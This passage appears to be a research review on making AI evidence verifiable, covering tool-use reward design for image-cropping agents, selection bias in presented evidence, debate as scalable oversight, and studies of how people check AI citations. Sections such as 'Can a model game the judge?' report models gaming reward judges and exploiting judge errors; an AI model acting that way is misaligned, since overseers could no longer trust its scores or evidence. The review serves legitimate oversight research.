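The reward can also cover what the model writes after a tool call. In *Making Every Tool Call Count*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that could use cropping, image search and text search. Before the reinforcement learning, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the agent's early attempts to write the necessary steps for each training question. Each step has a goal, a tool and the information to extract. If the question is who designed the building in a photo, the steps might be an image search to identify the building and a text search for its architect.

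The reward, NTEP-R (necessary tool-evidence path reward), is added to the usual ones for the answer and format. For a question with N necessary steps, it is:

R<sub>NTEP</sub> = [(1 − λ<sub>g</sub>) · H<sub>info</sub> + λ<sub>g</sub> · H<sub>goal</sub> − λ<sub>g</sub> · M − λ<sub>d</sub> · D] / N

- H<sub>goal</sub> is the number of necessary goals that the agent's calls aimed at.
- H<sub>info</sub> is the number of necessary pieces of information that the agent wrote down after a call.
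- M is the number of calls that matched no goal.
- D is the number of calls that repeated a goal.

Suppose λ<sub>g</sub> is 0.5. An agent makes both searches and names the building, but it overlooks the architect in the results and then makes an irrelevant call. It earns (0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 2 − 0.5 · 1) / 2 = 0.5, while a run without these mistakes earns 1.

The main effect was on efficiency. The NTEP-R agent averaged 69.7% across seven benchmarks with 1.55 tool calls per question. An agent rewarded only for its answers and format averaged 69.6% with 3.11 calls, but it trained on a smaller set of questions, so the comparison isn't exact. In a sample of 300 runs, a judge model labeled 78.8% of the NTEP-R agent's calls as both necessary and used, compared with 69.0% for SenseNova-MARS-8B, a rival agent with the same tools.

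"Used" here is a judgment based on the transcript, not on an intervention test. The training check is also weaker than it sounds, because the formula compares the agent's next piece of reasoning with the required information, not with the tool output. An agent that already knows the architect could pass by writing the name after the right search, whatever the search returned.

Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026), in *R²*, built a small intervention test into the training itself. After a crop, they take the reasoning the model has just written and measure how likely the model would have been to write it with the real crop and with random crops from the same image:

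d = average log-probability of the text with the real crop − the same average with random crops

If the two averages are −0.2 and −0.9, then d is 0.7, and each token was on average about twice as likely with the real crop (e<sup>0.7</sup> ≈ 2). A model that would write "I can see the cart" after any crop gets a score near 0. The method penalizes calls with low scores. It also penalizes every call on questions that a model can reliably answer without tools. It then favors attempts with lower total penalties, but only among correct ones, so a model can't gain by avoiding penalties and answering wrongly.

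Compared with ordinary GRPO on the same data, the method cut the average number of calls by 12.4%, from 1.13 to 0.99. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was nearly unchanged, at 68.1% and 68.0%, but V* accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.0%. The largest accuracy gain, from 47.6% to 61.5%, was on questions where access to tools had made the untrained model worse.

Fewer pointless crops make an evidence trail easier to read, but a model can avoid the penalty by calling the tool less often, without getting any better at reading its crops. The score also doesn't cover the final answer, so a model could raise it by describing irrelevant details of a crop and then answer from the whole image. Zhao, Wang and Yang describe the score as only a proxy for what a call contributed.

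### Training on questions that need the crop

FaithTwI, from November 2026, keeps an ordinary reward for correct answers but changes the questions. If a model can't answer a question from the whole image, it has to find and read the right crop to reliably answer correctly.

Zhao and colleagues first built a set of 13,000 questions of this kind. Software searched large images for objects no bigger than 64 by 64 pixels, and a language model wrote questions about them. The team rejected questions that had an ambiguous target or that the language model could answer without the image. Most of the remaining questions have a marked region that contains the evidence. For 7.5% of the questions, the team hid the evidence, so the correct response was that the question couldn't be answered. The team also edited irrelevant parts of some other images so that signs of editing wouldn't give away the unanswerable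 questions.

At each training step, the current model answers candidate questions several times from the whole image alone, and several times with the correct crop added. A question stays in if the crop helps enough:

accuracy(image + correct crop) − accuracy(image alone) ≥ δ

For example, suppose δ is 0.25. If the model is right in 2 of 8 attempts from the image alone and in 6 of 8 with the crop, the difference is 0.5 and the question stays. If the model later improves to 7 of 8 without the crop and 8 of 8 with it, the difference is 0.125 and the question drops out. Over all of training, 22.6% of the questions checked this way passed. The model doesn't get the correct crop during the training attempts, so it has to find the region itself.

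This selection can fail if the model always zooms, because the model may then do badly without the tool for lack of practice, making easy questions look as if they need a crop. The team therefore added a reward for answering directly. The model makes 12 attempts at each question. If at least six are correct, including at least three without the tool, each correct attempt without the tool earns a bonus of 0.2 on top of the 0.9 for a correct answer.

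FaithTwI scored 90.1% on V*, up from 78.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from. On HR-Bench 8K, the score rose from 67.9% to 77.3%. FaithTwI correctly reported whether the target was there for 94.5% of substituted crops, compared with 50.0% for DeepEyes, 55.2% for CodeV and 70.8% for Pixel-Reasoner. Human annotators found that when the first crop showed the wrong region, FaithTwI noticed and zoomed again in 92.4% of cases.

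Much of the gain in accuracy came without the crops. A version that trained and answered without the tool reached 86.9% on V*, a gain of 8.4 of the 11.6 points. The tool mattered more on the very large images of HR-Bench 8K. Before reinforcement learning, having the tool lowered accuracy there from 68.8% to 62.4%, but afterwards it raised accuracy from 71.5% to 77.3%. The trained model therefore needed the tool to answer at least 5.8% of those questions correctly.

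### What taught the model to read its crops

Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate 1,000 worked examples. When an example includes a crop, the text describes what the crop shows and states whether the target is fully, partly or not visible. The example then continues with an answer or a look elsewhere in the image. In some examples, the first crop misses the target and a correction follows. Zhao and colleagues left out each part of the method in turn to test how much it contributed.

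| Version | Recognition accuracy | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.5% | 77.3% |
| No reward for answering directly | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| No selection and no reward for answering directly | 91.9% | 71.9% |
| No unanswerable questions | 91.5% | 74.6% |
| No worked examples | 51.9% | 73.3% |

Without the worked examples, the model reported the target in 96.3% of the crops that lacked it, almost as often as DeepEyes. It had trained with the same question selection and rewards, so training on questions that need a crop was not enough to make it report crop contents accurately. Recognition was already 91.9% with the examples but without the selection or the direct-answer reward.

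This weakens the paper's explanation that false claims come from training questions that don't require zooming. It also qualifies the paper's conclusion that a model can learn truthful reading without direct supervision of its reasoning, because the worked examples included that supervision even though the reinforcement learning did not.

Together, the selection and the direct-answer reward raised accuracy on the largest images from 71.9% to 77.3%, but accuracy on V* was 90.1% with or without them. The direct-answer reward also depends on the selection. When the team kept the reward but removed the selection, the model almost stopped zooming, and by step 24 it made tool calls in fewer than 1% of its attempts.

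The content of the training examples seems to matter more than their number. CodeV was trained on 333,000 supervised examples and still made far more false denials than FaithTwI, which was trained on 1,000.

### Do the tests measure reliance?

The intervention tests of CodeV, SCCM and FaithTwI measure different things. For CodeV and SCCM, researchers changed the crops and checked the final answer. For FaithTwI, researchers changed the first crop and checked whether the model's next statement described it truthfully. Testing whether FaithTwI's final answers depend on its crops would require replacing every crop. If only the first were replaced, the model would usually detect the change, zoom again and answer correctly, so it would appear to ignore its crops.

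The main evidence that NTEP-R's agent uses its tool outputs comes from a model judge. For Observation Policy Optimization and R², the main evidence is accuracy and the number of tool calls, which can't show whether an answer came from a crop.

Peng and colleagues came closest to rewarding reliance itself, by rewarding crops only when they improved the answer. After this training, replacing the real crop with a random patch made a much larger difference than misplacing the crops did under SCCM, although the tests differed.

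### Can a model game the judge?

A model can learn to satisfy a judge without providing better evidence. When Liu and colleagues removed the minimality score from SCCM, the crops grew until some covered the entire image. The judge could answer from these, so the sufficiency score stayed high, but a crop of the whole image doesn't show a reader where to look. When Long and colleagues rewarded only calls made toward a necessary goal, without penalizing repeats, the agent made 5.36 calls per question. Its accuracy on search questions was 34.6%, compared with 59.4% under the full reward.

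Both failures were easy to spot from the size of the crops or the number of calls. CodeV's false denials were harder to find because its crops looked good and its answers were accurate. Another team found them by checking the model's statements, which TAPO's judge had never received.

It helps to evaluate a model with a different judge from the one used in training. Liu and colleagues trained with Qwen2.5-VL-72B and evaluated with GPT-4o, so their model's better scores don't depend on one judge's errors, though both judges could make the same ones. Long and colleagues had people check 100 randomly chosen judgments and found 97% agreement. But a random sample contains mostly ordinary cases, and reinforcement learning favors whatever the judge overrates. An audit would be more likely to catch a model gaming the judge if it focused on the highest-scoring attempts.

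FaithTwI avoids part of this problem because its judge only compares the final answer with a reference answer during reinforcement learning and doesn't score the crops. The model therefore gains nothing from a crop that merely looks relevant. But the method requires knowing in advance where the evidence is. Software can mark a small object in a photograph, but it would be much harder to mark everything in a patient's file that bears on a diagnosis.

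## Can genuine evidence still mislead?

Genuine evidence can mislead when whoever presents it also chooses it. A system can show an authentic result that supports its claim and leave out nine that count against it. Readers can correct for this if they know how the system chose its evidence. An opponent with access to the same material can also show them what the system left out.

### One abnormal result out of ten

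Suppose a patient has ten independent tests for a disease. Each test gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy patients and detects the disease in 90% of ill ones. A system looks through the results and, if any are abnormal, shows the doctor one of them. The chance that a healthy patient has at least one abnormal result is

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40%

Suppose also that 10% of patients have the disease. A doctor who takes the abnormal result for the outcome of one randomly chosen test would calculate the chance of disease as

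(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

But the system finds an abnormal result for practically every ill patient and for 40% of healthy ones, so the correct figure is

(0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 22%

The result is authentic and supports the diagnosis a little, raising its probability from 10% to 22%. The doctor goes wrong by misjudging how the result was selected. If there were fifty tests to choose from, the correct probability would be about 11%, so the abnormal result would be almost no evidence for the diagnosis.

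The full set of results would nearly settle the question. If the other nine are normal, the patient is almost certainly healthy, because an ill patient would have nine normal results about once in 100 million cases. Real tests often share sources of error, which would make these figures less extreme. Under a rule like SmartSnap's, a verifier assumes that anything not shown did not happen. This would not help the doctor, who would treat the nine normal results as tests nobody ran.

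Language models can make the same mistake when they are the readers. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), a model reads a feed of short posts that someone has selected and ordered to suggest a false or unproven conclusion. Each post is accurate, so checking them one by one would reveal nothing wrong. The study distinguishes between the truth of each post, what the posts support together, and what the model ends up accepting.

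### When the choice of evidence gives the answer away

A selection of evidence can also encode the verdict in a way no reader would notice. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines explanation methods that train two models together. A selector sees a whole image and picks out a few pixels, and a predictor classifies the image from those pixels alone. If the predictor is usually right, the pixels seem to be good evidence for its answer.

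One such method, L2X, identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. No single pixel can distinguish a 3 from a 7. The selector had already classified the digit, and the predictor had learned to infer it from the pixel's position. For example, a pixel near the top left might stand for 3 and one near the bottom for 7. Each image has 784 pixels, more than enough to assign a different position to each of the ten digits.

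Jethani and colleagues prove that this kind of training favors such codes. If the image fully determines the class, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and training penalizes each extra pixel selected, the best-scoring selector never picks more than one pixel.

To detect the codes, the team trained a separate evaluator on images with randomly chosen pixels hidden, so it learned what pixels show about a digit without learning what a particular selector's choices meant.

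| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the separate evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Given only the pixels L2X selected, the evaluator identified digits barely more accurately than by guessing among the ten. REAL-X, the team's own method, avoids most of the problem by training its predictor on random selections too. The evaluator's training matters because an evaluator trained on a selector's own choices could also learn the code.

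The team repeated the test on chest X-rays, this time to recognize an enlarged heart. L2X was right 75.0% of the time with its own predictor and 54.0% with the separate evaluator. Two radiologists then ranked the regions chosen by four methods on 50 X-rays, based on whether the regions gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57. The radiologists could therefore see that L2X's regions were poor evidence, at least when they had better ones to compare them with.

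The same kind of training can hide the fact that determined which evidence was relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. When a patient has chest pain, doctors need images of the heart if troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal. A selector can show the heart images without the blood test, because choosing those images already implies that the troponin was abnormal. In artificial data with this structure, three methods that train both models together selected the deciding value in 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always selected it.

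These results suggest a risk in training a judge model alongside a model that crops images. The judge could learn to infer the verdict from the crop coordinates. A judge that stays fixed during training can't learn to do this, but the cropping model may still learn which crops the judge tends to accept.

### How to respond to a speaker who picks the evidence

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) worked out how a listener should decide when the speaker always wants the answer to be yes and knows two facts, only one of which the listener can check. In one example, an employer wants to hire an applicant whose average performance in two earlier jobs was good enough, but has time to call only one former employer.

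Suppose performance in each job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the applicant deserves the job if the average is at least 1/2. The employer could use any of these rules:

| Whom the employer calls | Score needed | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first former employer | 1/2 | 1 in 4 |
| The one the applicant picks | 1/2 | 1 in 4 |
| The one the applicant picks | 2/3 | 1 in 6 |

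Under the second rule, all the errors are bad hires, because an applicant needs only one decent reference and will pick the better one. The third rule requires a stronger reference, which makes the applicant's choice useful. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can have an error rate below 1 in 6 here. A reader checking an AI system's evidence can likewise require stronger support from a crop the system picked than from one the reader picked.

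Some error is unavoidable when an employer judges each applicant on one reference. Suppose one applicant did well in both of two previous jobs, another did well only in the first job, and a third did well only in the second. Only the applicant who did well in both deserves to be hired. If the employer hires on one good reference, an applicant with only that good reference can make the same claim and get the job. If the employer refuses, the deserving applicant loses out. The chances of a wrong decision for these three applicants therefore add up to at least 1 under any such rule.

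Choosing at random which fact to check can help when a claim depends on how facts relate to each other. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can question only one. Each witness could have given any of ten accounts, with all 100 combinations equally likely, so the accounts agree in 10 of them. If they agree, the lawyer has to misreport at least one account to claim a contradiction. A judge who hears the lawyer's report of both accounts and then picks a witness at random will expose the lie half the time and decide wrongly in 5% of cases, compared with 9% under the best rule that doesn't use chance.

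With two facts and one check, the listener can always keep the error rate to 1/3 or less. This guarantee assumes that the check reveals the truth, that the listener knows how likely each combination of facts is, and that the speaker responds to a rule the listener will follow. Readers of AI output rarely know those probabilities, but they can still check a finding at random, provided the system states all its findings before they choose which one to check.

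### Testing features with a hostile selector

Another approach is to test whether the same kind of evidence could support the wrong answer. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) do this with three programs in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*. Merlin picks a feature of an image, such as a small region, to help a classifier called Arthur name the correct class. Morgana picks a feature to make Arthur name a wrong one. Arthur receives only the feature, is not told which program picked it, and may answer "don't know".

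Suppose the classes are boats and islands, and every image contains sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, although neither patch distinguishes a boat from an island. Morgana can defeat this code by sending the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then has to stop accepting sky as proof of an island, so Merlin has to send something that appears only with islands.

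Two error rates measure how well this works. The first, ε<sub>c</sub>, is the share of images that Arthur fails to classify correctly from Merlin's feature. The second, ε<sub>s</sub>, is the share for which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class. Both use the worse of the two classes. The result of interest is the precision of Merlin's features, which is the average chance that another image with the same feature belongs to the same class. For two equally common classes, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

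precision ≥ 1 − ε<sub>c</sub> − kε<sub>s</sub> / (1 − ε<sub>c</sub> + kε<sub>s</sub>), where k = κ / α

The number α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on images where a misleading feature exists, and it falls if Morgana is a weak searcher. The number κ measures a quirk of the data that can hide a code from Morgana. If both error rates are 5% and k is 1, the precision is at least 90%. This guaranteed minimum drops to 71% if k is 6 and to 56% if k is 12.

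The paper illustrates κ with pictures of fish and fruit, in an example where κ is 6. One class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture that shows six fruits. The other class has six pictures that each show a single fruit, and one that shows all six fish. Merlin can send a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. Each particular fish appears once in each class, so it doesn't indicate which class a picture belongs to. Yet Morgana can exploit this code in only two of the 14 pictures.

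A second theorem doesn't need κ and α because it assumes that Morgana searches every possible feature and always finds a misleading one if it exists. If the error rate is then ε, Merlin's features fully determine the class within some subset containing at least 1 − ε of the data. In the fish example, this subset leaves out the two crowded pictures. Both theorems assume that there are two classes and that every image has a single correct class.

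These assumptions are hard to confirm for ordinary photographs. Wäldchen and colleagues can't yet check whether a dataset has a small κ, and *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on their method, acknowledges that searching exhaustively for Morgana's best move isn't feasible on high-dimensional data. The guarantee also assumes a classifier that sees only the selected feature, but most models that crop images still receive the whole image.

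The method exposed a hidden criterion in a small experiment. The team trained a classifier on census data to accept only men for a job, while penalizing Merlin for showing a person's sex. Without Morgana's influence on training, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur learned to infer sex from which feature it saw. When the team required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to showing sex. A larger penalty stopped this, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance.

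The team had removed marital status and family relationship from the data because they correlate with sex. If the team had kept them, Merlin could have used them to communicate a person's sex. A feature can therefore pass Morgana's test and still be an unacceptable reason for a decision.

### Giving an opponent access to the evidence

An opponent can point out what the first speaker omitted. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for competing answers before a human judge. They based the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

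An opponent can make a short check enough to expose a false claim. Suppose Alice misstates how many prime numbers there are below one million. When she splits her total into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, at least one count must also be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. They keep halving the range, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. This works only if Bob can find every error and the judge can settle the last step.

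Irving and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. Two programs saw a digit that was hidden from the judge, a trained classifier. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, and could choose which pixels to reveal but not alter them. To win on an image, the honest program had to succeed against all nine possible wrong digits.

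| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins if the liar can change the claim | Honest wins if the liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The middle columns are fairer to compare because the judge chose among all ten digits in both, while in the last column it compared only the two digits under debate. Making the liar commit to one digit helped a great deal, since pixels that suggest an 8 at first and a 3 later don't together support either.

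Most of the successful lies were that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The programs could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest program could not show the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke. An opponent also needs to be able to show what is missing.

An opponent also needs to be allowed to show enough evidence. In the example of the ten tests, an opponent who may show only one normal result lowers the estimated chance of disease from 22% to about 15%, because most ill patients have at least one normal result too. Showing all nine normal results practically rules the disease out.

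### Debates with verified quotations

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with human experts, most of them from New York University's debate team. The experts had read a science fiction story, and the judge, who had not, had to answer a hard question about it. The experts could quote short passages, which software marked as genuine. In a debate, one expert defended the correct answer and another a wrong one. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge talked to a single expert who had a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer.

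*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions, with language models as the experts and a tool that checked each quotation against the story. The table gives the judges' accuracy in both studies.

| Experts | Judges | One expert | Two opposing experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
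| GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 54% | 76% |

The first two rows come from Michael and colleagues and the last two from Khan and colleagues. These models are far behind current ones, so the results are mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI debaters can do, but they are still informative about selection.

Judges in the human consultancies saw more of the story than judges in the debates (5.8% compared with 3.5%) but decided less accurately. In 52% of the roughly 25 wrong verdicts after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest expert. All the quotations were genuine, but the expert had left that evidence out. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest expert had not made good use of the evidence in the story.

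Khan and colleagues made debaters and single consultants more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one another model rated most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Weak debating may explain why Michael and colleagues found no benefit with GPT-4, which quoted less than half as much as the human experts and often repeated itself.

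Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates with verified evidence. They warn that without verification, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and a judge who hadn't read the original couldn't tell.

### Newer results on debate

Debate has had mixed results since then, particularly when the judge is a language model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from, so the study tested opposing arguments without verified evidence. The researchers balanced the human judges so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic.

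People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall was not statistically significant.

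*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps to explain the mixed results. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and another criticized it before a weaker judge. Compared with consultancy, this helped in three of five combinations of models and had no effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two combinations without a benefit, the judges' rate of checking fell by tens of percentage points when a critic joined, so an opponent can make a judge less careful. Letting the two sides reply to each other had no measurable benefit, and one independent critique gave most of the improvement with less compute.

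Weak judges may do better when expert models try to resolve their disagreement than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. For one pair of models, the procedure beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger judges. However, two models that agree can leave out the same evidence, and then neither model has an incentive to show it to the judge.

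Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. In their review of this work, Carro and colleagues report that debaters trained against a weaker judge became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's errors. They credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that training through debate can reduce reward hacking compared with standard training on another model's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high reward without doing the task well.

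## Do people check the evidence, and do they decide better with it?

Many people don't check the evidence they are given, and evidence helps most when checking it is quick. In a 2025 experiment, 61% of participants never clicked a source. In a 2026 experiment that put the evidence on the same page as the claim, 64% opened every document. People also miss more errors when they read a model's justification of an answer than when they read passages from the source.

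### When checking is worth the effort

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's recommendation. In one of their examples, a person wants to know whether a maze has a way through. Searching for one can take a long time, but if the AI draws a route, the person can quickly check that it doesn't cross a wall.

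A simple formula shows when this saves time. Suppose the task takes T minutes to do from scratch, checking the evidence takes c minutes, and the AI is right with probability p. Someone who checks first and redoes the task only if the check fails will spend on average

c + (1 − p) · T

This is less than T if c < p · T. In the zip code example, suppose searching the document takes 10 minutes, reading page 5 takes 1 minute, and the model is right 80% of the time. Checking first takes 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 minutes on average. The formula assumes the check catches every error, but real checks miss some.

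How much work it takes to check the same evidence can depend on the question. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a route to one exit hardly helps, because the person still has to find the routes to the other two. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest route to all three would help. Similarly, a radiologist can see in seconds that the ruler on the nodule crop reads 9 mm, but has to go through the other slices to find out whether the nodule is larger on one of them, which is much of the work of measuring it.

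Text has the same problem. A highlighted sentence of praise doesn't show that a film review is positive, because the rest of the review may be negative. A single highlighted sentence is enough to answer a question like where Albert Einstein was born, if it comes from a trusted source and names Ulm.

Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments to see whether people with AI explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. They did better in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed checking, but not in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three, people with explanations did better than either alone, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern fits the argument that explanations help when they let people check the AI's answer, although Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations did so,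 and the tasks differed in other ways too.

### Why trust ratings don't measure good decisions

Overreliance is accepting a wrong output from an AI system, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Researchers need to measure both, because a person can avoid underreliance entirely by accepting every output, or overreliance by rejecting every output.

Even these measures can be misleading. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details and the same AI recommendation to lend. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so the same decision counts as good reliance in one case and overreliance in the other. They prefer to ask whether the person accepts the AI's advice when the AI is more likely to be right than the person.

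Trust ratings are a less direct measure of good decisions, because trust can rise for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is correct. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations. The citations were post-rationalizations by design, because software searched the web for pages matching ChatGPT's finished answer and then attached them. For some participants, it instead attached pages found for other people's questions.

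People gave higher trust ratings to answers with citations, but five citations raised the ratings no more than one did. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but the paper reports that even random citations raised trust compared with none.

Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). A check meant hovering over a citation to see its web address, so they probably read the cited page even less often. Trust was lower when participants checked, perhaps because distrustful people check more or because what they saw put them off. When people had checked a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as an answer with no citations (7.55 and 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance). The experiment didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so it can't show whether any of this trust was deserved.

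Satisfaction has the same weakness. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review an experiment in which people who searched with a language model enjoyed it more even when they made less accurate decisions. They recommend measuring separately whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, whether the check succeeds, and whether it changes the decision. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that measures of trust, reliance and acceptance may not show whether a medical system has any clinical benefit.

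### Sources reduce overreliance, but not by much

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured decisions directly by giving 308 American adults questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An assistant called Theta answered first and was right half the time. Its answers came alone, with a written explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The last column of the table averages accuracy over Theta's correct and wrong answers.

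| What came with the answer | Accepted a correct answer | Accepted a wrong answer | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more of both the correct and the wrong answers. Sources made people accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. But even with sources, participants accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, and their accuracy was close to the 50% they could have reached by guessing. This is partly because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones.

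The best format also depends on how often the AI is right. If people accepted answers at the same rates whatever the AI's accuracy, sources alone would be best for an assistant that is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, sources with an explanation would be better, because people would reject fewer correct answers. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, participants would score about 69% with sources alone and 74% with both, but 90% by accepting every answer. Evidence is therefore worth showing with a very accurate system only if it helps people catch errors without putting them off correct answers.

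Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source and 45 clicked on every question that had one. When Theta was wrong, participants got the answer right 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they didn't. So even when they opened a source, they still answered wrong in 63% of these cases, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Participants spent about 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. They chose whether to click, so the difference in accuracy may partly be because more careful participants clicked more.

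Contradictions in an explanation also helped participants reject wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. For example, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still accepted the three contradicted answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations, and the comparison is limited by having only three such questions.

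### Putting the evidence next to the claim

People may skip evidence because they have to click through to another website to see it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence on the same page as the verdict. They gave 208 people five minutes per claim to assess an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims. Each verdict came with two documents that participants could open with a click, plus an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or just a restatement of the verdict and its certainty.

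In the study by Warren and colleagues, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants clicked a source in about 26% of the cases where they could. Convenience probably explains some of the difference, but the tasks also differed. Warren and colleagues asked people to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, which may have encouraged them to check.

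Explanations reduced checking. Of the participants who got no real explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got explanations. The reduced checking didn't lead to clearly worse decisions. Participants used the AI's verdict in 73.4% of cases when it was correct and 35.7% when it was wrong, and neither figure differed reliably between the groups. The explanations quoted or summarized the documents, so a mismatch may have been easy to spot.

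The 35.7% isn't comparable with the 68.2% of wrong answers that people accepted with sources in the other experiment, because participants in this experiment could choose "do more research" without having noticed an error. They also all had the documents, so the experiment can't show how many wrong verdicts people would have accepted without them.

Warren and colleagues did not tell participants where the documents came from, and participants tried to work it out from the writing. Some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source. People might likewise put too much confidence in an exact measurement.

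General warnings seem to do little. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, and helped people detect errors in three kinds of task.

### Passages or a model's explanation

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters who wrote the evidence that people open. In the study, 162 people checked facts that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the extracted facts were wrong. One group could open the full article, another got the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the AI's answer, and the last got an explanation written by a language model.

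The last two rows of the table are approximate because they were calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates by assuming that exactly 30% of the facts were wrong.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Facts accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
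| Correct facts accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Errors caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but they made very different kinds of mistakes. People who read the explanations accepted almost everything, so they rarely rejected a correct fact but missed most of the wrong ones. Their accuracy on wrong facts was 1.18 standard deviations below that of the full-article group and 1.78 below that of the passage group, both very large effects. They also trusted the AI most, although it gave every group the same facts.

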